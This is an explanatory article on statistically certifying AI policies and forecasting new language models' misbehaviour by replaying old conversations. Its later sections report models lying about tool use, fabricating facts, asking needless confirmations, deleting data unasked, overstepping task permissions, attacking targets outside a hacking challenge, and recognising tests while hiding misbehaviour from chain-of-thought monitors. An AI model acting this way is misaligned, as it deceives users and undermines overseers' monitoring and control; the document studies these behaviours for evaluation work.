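How many records are enough depends on the *margin* $\gamma$, the amount by which the safe policy's failure rate lies below the budget. When the policy always takes one action, a record contributes $W$ if it shows that action failing and 0 otherwise. These contributions have a variance of about $W$ times the failure rate, so the estimate has a typical error of about $\sqrt{Wu/n}$. That error must be well below $\gamma$, which requires $n$ to be much larger than $Wu/\gamma^2$. The theorem makes this exact. If exactly one candidate is safe, the procedure finds and certifies it with probability at least $1-\beta$ whenever

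$$n\ \ge\ \frac{32\,W\,u}{\gamma^2}\,\ln\frac{2K}{\delta_*},\qquad \delta_*=\min(\delta,\beta/2).$$

For a 1% budget, a margin of 0.5 percentage points, a 5% error and a 90% chance of success, the formula gives about 47,000 records for one candidate at $W=1$ and 944,000 at $W=20$. The theorem covers only two or more candidates, but a more general result in the paper covers one, using the safe policy's own failure rate of 0.5% in place of the budget. If the policy always takes the same action, the operator can also keep only the records of that action and count the failures, as in a direct test.

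| Method, one candidate | $W=1$ | $W=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem's formula | 47,000 | 944,000 |
| General result, with the policy's own failure rate | 28,000 | 561,000 |
| Exact count of the action's failures | 2,550 | 51,000 |

In each row, the number of records grows in proportion to $W$. Bourigault and Bourigault also prove that no method can avoid this growth, or the growth with $1/\gamma^2$ and $\ln K$, across their family of examples. Their upper and lower bounds have the same form but very different constants. For two candidates and the numbers above, $56{,}000\,W$ records are enough and at least $59\,W$ are necessary. The theorem is therefore more useful for estimating how the requirement changes than for estimating its size. In simulations, the certificate needed at most about a sixth as many records as the upper bound.

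The results cover one decision per request. If an analyst applies the same certificate to sequences by weighting each whole run, a ratio of 2 at each of ten steps makes $W$ equal to 1,024. The general result then requires about 29 million runs.

### What a summary of the log can lose

Many organisations do not keep every record. Suppose a company stores, for each request, the policy's weight if the request stayed within budget and 0 otherwise. These values are enough for an unbiased estimate of the success rate, but a 0 can mean either that the policy's action failed or that the logging policy chose a different action.

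With 51,000 records and $W=20$, the log contains about 2,550 uses of the policy's action. An action that fails 1% of the time would fail about 26 times, and one that fails 0.5% of the time about 13 times, a difference clear enough to tell the two rates apart. But the summary contains only the successes, about 2,525 in the first case and 2,537 in the second. Random variation in how often the logging policy took the action typically changes that number by about 49, so a difference of 12 or 13 is too small to detect.

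Bourigault and Bourigault prove that no method can avoid this loss using only the summary. For a small budget, the number of records needed rises by a factor of roughly $(1-u)/u$, or 99 when the budget is 1%. In the example with $W=20$, the inequality in their proof implies that the company needs at least 3.6 million records. If it also knows how often the log contains the action, 51,000 are enough. When $W=1$ and there is a single candidate, the loss disappears because every record that is not a success must be a failure.

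The remedy requires little storage if the company adopts it before deleting the log. In the simple example, the company only needs to store the number of times each action appears. If weights vary between records, it stores the sum of the weights and the sum of their squares for each candidate, both over all records and over the successes alone. The certificate requires only the sums for the failures, which the company can calculate by subtracting the sums for the successes from the sums for all records.

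The paper tests this on RouterBench, a set of 36,481 prompts with results from five language models. A *router* sends each request to one of the models. The 32 candidate routers balanced answer quality against cost. The table shows how many records each bound needed for a 90% chance of certifying a router when models in the log were assigned uniformly at random.

| Share of requests that must stay within budget | Bound from failures | Bound from successes |
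|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 7,300 |
| 95% | 1,900 | 26,700 |
| 99% | 8,600 | more than 300,000 |

The choice of bound also changed which router the operator could use. With 3,640 records and a 95% requirement, the failure-based certificate allowed routers with an average quality score of 0.607, while the success-based one almost always made the operator return to the reference router, which scored 0.305. A method that used successes but also took the weights into account did about as well as the best failure-based methods, so the disadvantage comes from lacking information about the weights, not from counting successes. Bourigault and Bourigault do not show how often companies keep only the less informative summary.

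A second study certified a router for reasoning problems and then tested it on new ones. The certified upper bound on the share of answers exceeding the length budget was 9.7%, and the actual share was 5.1% (102 of 2,000). Routers are a favourable case because every candidate router chooses among models already in the log, whereas a new language model may write replies that no log contains.

### A coverage check before the certificate

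Steier proposes a two-stage gate. The first stage checks whether the data cover the candidate policy well enough for analysis to be worthwhile. The second checks a certificate, which in this proposal is an upper bound on how far the policy falls short of the best possible one. The organisation deploys the policy only if it passes both stages.

For the coverage check, the analyst simulates the candidate in a model fitted to the log. A classifier then learns to distinguish the simulated state-action pairs from the logged ones, and its output gives an estimated weight for each logged pair. The data pass if three conditions hold:

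- The effective sample size is at least 200 at every step.
- The 99th percentile of the weights is at most 30.
- The 95th percentile of the *leverage scores* is at most 0.5. A leverage score is high when few other records have similar features.

Steier illustrates the gate with a $10\times10$ grid world and 5,000 runs of a random policy. The candidate policy fails all three conditions, with an effective sample size of 74, a weight percentile of 115 and a leverage percentile of 0.81. The analyst then collects 200 runs with the candidate, plus some random exploration. The figures improve to 312, 21 and 0.42, and the certificate is 0.12 against a tolerance of 0.15, so the policy passes. In a hospital, collecting those extra runs would mean trying the policy on patients before it had passed.

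Steier acknowledges that the thresholds are practical defaults without a statistical guarantee. The check also computes all three measures on logged records only. The first three-action example would therefore pass even though its log has no record of C, because the effective sample size is 265, the largest weight is 3 and every leverage score is at most 0.01. Steier also recommends looking at a map of where the log and the policy go, which would reveal that C is missing, but the automatic check does not include it. An organisation that uses such a gate should separately calculate how often the policy takes unlogged actions.

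### Clean training data and the policy trained on them

Another approach certifies the data before anyone trains a policy. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) starts with recorded runs of simulated robots, some of which exceeded a cost budget. The method uses comparisons of short clips to learn which states look safer, and gives each run the average score of its states. It then selects the highest-scoring runs and trains a policy to imitate them.

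To decide how many runs to keep, the method draws 200 at random and labels each one unsafe if it exceeded its budget. It first tests the 15% of runs with the highest scores, a group that contains about 30 of the 200 labelled runs. The group passes if at most about four of those 30 are unsafe, which is few enough to conclude, with a 10% error rate, that no more than 25% of the group is unsafe. If the group passes, the method tests a larger one, and it stops at the first group that fails. Because the order is fixed in advance, the tests need no further correction for multiple testing. The method can issue a false certificate only if the first group that is truly more than 25% unsafe passes its test, which happens with probability at most 10%.

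The certificate does not directly guarantee anything about the trained policy. At the 25% limit, the method certified data for four of the fifteen main tasks and returned a cautious selection, marked as uncertified, for the others. The trained policies kept their average cost within budget on twelve tasks.

One of the three exceptions was Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. Only 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, but the policy trained on them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. Haroon and Fleming's discussion calls this selection certified, but their results show it was the uncertified fallback. At a looser limit of 40%, the method did certify data for Swimmer, and the resulting policies had an average cost of 24. Policies trained on one certified selection, in which 33% of runs were unsafe, averaged 96, with large differences between training runs.

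Imitating only the runs known to be within budget did not solve the problem, as the resulting policies still had an average cost of 37 on Swimmer. A larger, uncertified selection of runs lowered the cost to 15, so a lack of training data was probably part of the cause. An imitator also makes small mistakes, which can take it to states that the selected runs never visited.

Certifying a policy's behaviour requires evidence about the policy itself. Haroon and Fleming ran their trained policies in simulation and applied an exact binomial bound, the general form of the $3/n$ rule. The upper bound on the chance that a run exceeds its budget, pooled over all fifteen tasks, was 22% for their method and 63% for imitating all the data. The pooled bound may not hold for an individual task such as Swimmer.

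### How often is an issued certificate wrong?

A permitted error of 5% limits the chance that an unsafe policy passes, but the share of issued certificates that are wrong can be much higher than 5%. Suppose 100 organisations each test one policy, and 90 of the policies are unsafe. If each unsafe policy has a 5% chance of passing and each safe one a 90% chance, an average of 4.5 unsafe and 9 safe policies pass, so about a third of the certificates are wrong.

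In 6,000 simulated repetitions of a navigation task called PointGoal2, Haroon and Fleming's method issued 283 certificates. All of them were false, because even the best group of runs was more than 25% unsafe. The guarantee still held, because it allows false certificates in up to 10% of all repetitions, and these made up 4.7%. On a similar task, PointGoal1, the method certified data 65% of the time, and about 7% of those certificates were false.

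The share of issued certificates that are false is at most $\delta$ divided by the probability of issuing one. This limit is 15% for PointGoal1 and too high to be useful for PointGoal2. A certificate is therefore more trustworthy if the same procedure would usually issue one with a different random sample. An analyst can estimate how often it would from the data.

### What every certificate takes for granted

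The permitted error covers only chance in the data. It does not cover the possibility that one of the following conditions is false:

- *Support.* If the logging policy never takes some of the new policy's actions, a bound computed from recorded failures treats those actions as harmless.
- *An unchanged environment.* Suppose a policy fails in 0.5% of cases, comfortably below a 1% budget. If 5% of future requests are of a new kind that fails 20% of the time, the overall failure rate rises to about 1.5%.
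- *Correct logging probabilities.* Suppose the log states that an action had a probability of 10% when it was really 5%. The weights are then half as large as they should be, so a policy that always takes this action and fails 1.6% of the time appears to fail 0.8% of the time. More data would only make the wrong figure more precise. In this case the average weight would be about 0.5 instead of 1, which should alert the analyst.
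- *A correct measure of harm.* If reviewers notice only half of all failures, a bound of 1% on recorded failures allows a true rate of 2%. The definition of failure can also be too narrow. The certificate for routers limits how often a request exceeds its budget, but not by how much.

After deployment, the policy's own results can provide a new bound on its failure rate that does not depend on the old log's support or probabilities. About 300 uses without a failure would again give a bound of 1%, provided that later uses resemble them and that someone would have noticed a failure.

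## How well do old conversations predict a new language model's behaviour?

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is also a policy. The context is the conversation so far, the action is the next reply, and a failure might be falsely claiming to have finished a task. Before releasing a new model, its developer wants to know how often it will fail in such ways, and usually has millions of conversations with the previous model to learn from.

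Importance weighting is of little use here. A reply is a series of *tokens* (words or pieces of words), each with its own ratio. These ratios are multiplied together, so the weights become huge, as they do for long runs. If the new model is 10% more likely than the old one to choose each token of a 500-token reply, the weight is about $5\times10^{20}$.

But the developer can show the new model an old conversation, let it write its own reply, and grade that reply without sending it to anyone. This works even for replies the old model never gave, so the gaps in the data are contexts that don't appear in the old conversations.

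### Replaying old conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses old conversations to forecast a new model's behaviour. OpenAI picks conversations with the old model at random, cuts each one off after one of the user's messages, and has the candidate model write the next reply. A third model grades the replies for various kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast, which OpenAI checks after the release by grading real conversations in the same way.

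Let $D_Y$ be the distribution of contexts that arise when people use model $Y$, and let $g(h,y)$ be 1 if reply $y$ to context $h$ is a failure and 0 otherwise. The forecast for a new model $X$ and its actual failure rate are

$$r(X\to Y)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim D_Y}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim X(\cdot\mid h)}\big[g(h,y)\big],\qquad r(X)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim D_X}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim X(\cdot\mid h)}\big[g(h,y)\big].$$

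If the replay is faithful, the forecast and the actual failure rate differ only in where the contexts come from. Suppose the forecast is 10 failures per 100,000 replies. After release, 1% of contexts are of a kind missing from the old conversations, and the new model fails in 1% of those. The actual rate is then about 20 per 100,000, and replaying more old conversations would not reveal the difference.

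A conversation's first message depends little on which model will answer it. But by the tenth message, the context contains nine replies from the old model and the user's reactions to them, and the conversation might have gone differently with the new model. People may also bring harder tasks to a more capable model, and a new tool creates situations that no earlier conversation contains. Williams and colleagues replay only one reply per conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates.

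### Forecasts and outcomes for GPT-5.4

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four successive models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business customers, the coding tool Codex and conversations with attached files.

Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.2 conversations to forecast GPT-5.4's rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of deception or evasion. In *calculator hacking*, for example, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The table shows six of the forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

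| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecasts for the first three behaviours were good, but calculator hacking occurred 21 times as often as forecast. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across 60 forecasts for three releases.

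Williams and colleagues compared replay with two simpler methods. One, Challenging Prompts, tests each model on real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, but it covers only nine of the harmful-content categories. The other uses the previous model's rates as predictions for the new model.

Replay was better than Challenging Prompts at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Over the three releases, the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 comparable cases. Replay got the direction right in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times.

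Three of the baseline's six misses concern extremism. None of the models gave an unsafe reply to the extremism prompts, so the baseline could not predict a change in either direction. The actual extremism rates are also based on very few cases, since a rate of 2 per 100,000 means about four in a sample of 200,000.

Replay did not beat the assumption that nothing changes. For GPT-5.4, it was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score, which measures how probable a forecast made the observed number of failures, was slightly worse. This result came mostly from three categories. Replay scored much worse on fabricated facts and calculator hacking and much better on lying about tools, while the differences in the other 17 almost cancelled out.

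Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was closer than a forecast of no change in 8. OpenAI emphasises this result because large changes matter most for a decision to release. But nobody knows before the release which rates will change, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on categories selected because they changed. Replay's forecasts of large changes were less reliable. In eight categories, replay forecast a rate that differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and only five of those rates moved in the forecast direction.

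Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts before the release in March 2026, but revised them in April after making the replay more realistic. They did not look at the outcomes until the next day, so the outcomes could not have influenced the forecasts. They later corrected mistakes in the figures for both baselines. With the corrected figures, replay's rate forecasts still scored better than those from Challenging Prompts ($p=0.047$), but the team does not treat this as confirmation because it made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

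### Imperfect replay or missing contexts?

To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's own conversations. This splits the error of each forecast into two factors:

$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The first factor compares old contexts with new ones while keeping everything else the same. The second compares a replay with reality on the same contexts, so it would be 1 if the replay were perfect.

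Most of the large errors came from imperfect replay. With a perfect replay, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Old contexts can therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 of the error for calculator hacking, and imperfect replay accounts for the remaining factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the replay was imperfect mainly because it ran on different software from the live service, a problem they have since fixed.

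This is evidence that poor coverage isn't the main source of error in predicting common behaviour in chat. GPT-5.4's own conversations include its earlier replies and users' reactions to them, so the comparison includes contexts that the new model itself created. But it covers only two weeks soon after the release, and two similar versions of the same product. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show the method would still work if a model's capabilities changed suddenly.

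Contexts also change while a model stays the same. In the typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. OpenAI's adjustments to the models' instructions may explain part of the weekly variation, however. Using only the most recent conversations might therefore improve the forecasts.

Much older conversations give less accurate predictions. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who had free access to earlier OpenAI models and agreed to publication. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI conversations. The WildChat predictions still identified which of two models would do better in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside researchers, who cannot see OpenAI's private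 data, could use WildChat for rough estimates.

Old chats predict the behaviour of *agents*, models that carry out tasks with tools, less well. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the WildChat test to five models and found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate. They report errors about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agents' work as for the rest. That ratio is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, including these six, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A gap is plausible, though, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages.

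### Agents and simulated tools

A chat reply can be graded as soon as the model has written it. A coding agent may make hundreds of *tool calls*, such as opening a file or running a program, and each result affects what it does next. Testing a new agent on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Recorded results from an older agent aren't enough either, because the new agent may issue commands that the older one didn't.

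Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the results of tool calls. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees for which the complete code was available. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and a read-only version of network services. It could also run some commands in the copy.

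A separate model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no such help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. A perfect simulation would score 50%. A high score doesn't prove that the agent misbehaves at the right rate, but when Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, the rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones.

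The original session helps less when the new agent does something very different, because the simulator must then predict the output of commands that the session doesn't contain. Like any extrapolation from a fitted model, the prediction can look realistic and still be wrong.

In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train a simulator on the log. For a shopping agent, the simulator generates the next web page, the agent reads it and chooses an action, and this repeats until the task ends. A reward model scores each simulated run, and the average score is the estimate of the agent's value.

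The simulator is a *diffusion model*, which gradually turns random noise into a representation of the whole page. A model that writes the page word by word can make an early mistake that affects everything after it. The diffusion model avoids this within a page, although errors can still build up from one page to the next. Liu and colleagues report that their method ranks agents correctly on a range of tasks and outperforms classical off-policy estimators.

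The simulator favours pages on which the logged agents acted as the new agent probably would. This keeps the simulated runs close to the log, but it can make the environment appear to behave differently. Suppose a click leads to page X or page Y with equal probability, and only one action remains. The new agent always chooses "buy", while the logged agents chose it 90% of the time on X and 10% of the time on Y. With this guidance at full strength, the formula makes the simulator show X 90% of the time, although the real site would show it half the time.

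Even when the log is modelled perfectly and the guidance has its standard strength, Liu and colleagues' formula recovers the new agent's true distribution of runs only in special cases, such as when the logging policy chooses uniformly among a fixed number of actions. They state that those two conditions are enough, but in general the formula multiplies the two policies' probabilities when it should replace the logging policy's with the new agent's. Weakening the guidance can reduce this distortion, but it can't make up for the lack of evidence about actions outside the log. The simulator draws its pages from patterns in the log, so it will produce a familiar-looking page even after a click that no logged agent made. Evaluators should therefore check separately how often the new agent takes such actions.

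### Errors in the grades

Every forecast also depends on the grader. To detect deception, OpenAI's grader reads the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning the model writes before replying. Outside researchers usually can't see this reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error of the WildChat predictions for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

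Human graders could correct an automatic one, but their time is expensive, and their existing grades are usually for an older model's replies. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, combine $n$ human grades $g_i$ for the old model's replies $z_i$ with automatic grades $\hat g$ for $N$ replies $\tilde z_j$ from the new one:

$$\hat V=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat g(\tilde z_j)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\big(g_i-\hat g(z_i)\big).$$

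This resembles the doubly robust estimator, with the automatic grader as the reward model, except that the weights $w_i$ don't require the probability of any reply. Xiang and colleagues represent every prompt and reply as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. They then choose the weights by *optimal transport*, which moves one distribution onto another in the way that minimises a total penalty that depends on distance. In the basic version, each new reply's share of the weight goes to the closest old reply.

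Suppose an automatic grader gives the new model an average of 0.80, but grades refusals 0.10 too high and everything else correctly. The old model refused 10% of the time and the new one refuses 50% of the time. An unweighted correction from the old replies subtracts 0.01, which gives 0.79. If every refusal is closest to another refusal, the weighted correction subtracts 0.05 and gives the right answer, 0.75.

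In a simulation with 1,000 graded and 2,000 ungraded replies, this method had the smallest average error as the two models became more different. Nearly all the ordinary importance weights were close to zero, so the correction had almost no effect. On real language-model tasks, Xiang and colleagues found that several weak graders combined this way could approach a stronger grader and sometimes beat it.

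The method assumes that both models receive the same distribution of prompts, so it cannot correct for new contexts. It can also hide cases where the old replies include nothing like a new one. Every new reply has a closest old reply, even if the two are completely different, and the weights always add up to 1, so their average doesn't reveal this. An analyst should instead check the distance from each new reply to its closest old reply, since a large distance means that no human has graded anything similar.

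### Forecasts since GPT-5.4

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts in its models' safety reports. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) describes the method as experimental and its estimates as sometimes significantly biased. Those forecasts were never fairly tested, because by the time the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) came out, OpenAI had changed its replay software too much to compare them with GPT-5.5's actual rates.

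OpenAI compared a replay of Sol, the main GPT-5.6 model, with a replay of GPT-5.5, which cancels out errors that affect both equally. OpenAI forecast roughly the same amount of harmful content overall, with sexual content rising from 50 to 70 cases per 100,000 replies and harmful mental-health replies falling from 30 to 20. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

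OpenAI also forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5 when OpenAI staff used it for coding. These are actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI says it saw increases of similar size when it monitored actual internal use. This supports the forecast, although some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

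For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the monitor flagged severe behaviour in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a reduction of 53%. If the two counts are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%. The card's section on this forecast does not compare the earlier GPT-5.6 forecasts with that model's behaviour after release.

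The monitor judges behaviour partly from the chain of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour there. Some of the reduction in flags could therefore be due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

Astra also seemed to recognise some of the coding replays as tests. Chat replays had largely avoided this problem. A detector built on GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, close to the 5.4% for real conversations, compared with at least 98.9% of each group of conventional tests. In the coding replays, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. Awareness is therefore less likely to explain the whole reduction, but a model can recognise a test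 without writing that down.

### Failures and contexts that replay misses

Replay can detect only failures common enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. By the $3/n$ rule, 200,000 replies without a failure would only rule out rates above about one in 67,000. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten failures daily.

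The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automatic audit of replayed conversations would have caught it before release. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. They conclude that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, but they assume that the audit detects any behaviour that appears at least ten times. The only evidence for this assumption is the calculator hacking result, and that behaviour was fairly common.

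Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the contexts where failures are likely and correcting the estimate for the uneven sample. That would help with rare failures in known contexts. In general, a test sample provides little evidence about failures that occur only in contexts that are rare in testing but become common in use.

An outside test of Astra shows how much context can matter. The UK AI Security Institute gave the model difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. In OpenAI's replay of ordinary coding tasks, the monitor flagged severe behaviour in 0.063% of cases. The two tests measure different things, and Astra often considered that the hacking challenge might be simulated. But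 the coding replays alone would have given no reason to expect a figure like 12%.

Old conversations are even less useful for a new kind of product. In late September, OpenAI launched *dots*, agents based on Astra that run continuously, have their own computer and browser, and contact people by email and text message. To test them, OpenAI wrote new scenarios in which an agent works through a chain of tasks with changing permissions. The agent overstepped the limits of a task in 8.6% of runs when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten, though never with severe consequences. Having the new model redo a single reply in an old conversation would not show this increase, because the old model would have taken all the earlier steps.

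Real contexts for a new product have to come from people using it. OpenAI's employees used dots before the launch, and the company replayed 5,000 of the resulting requests to see how often a second model, which reviews risky actions, would block them.
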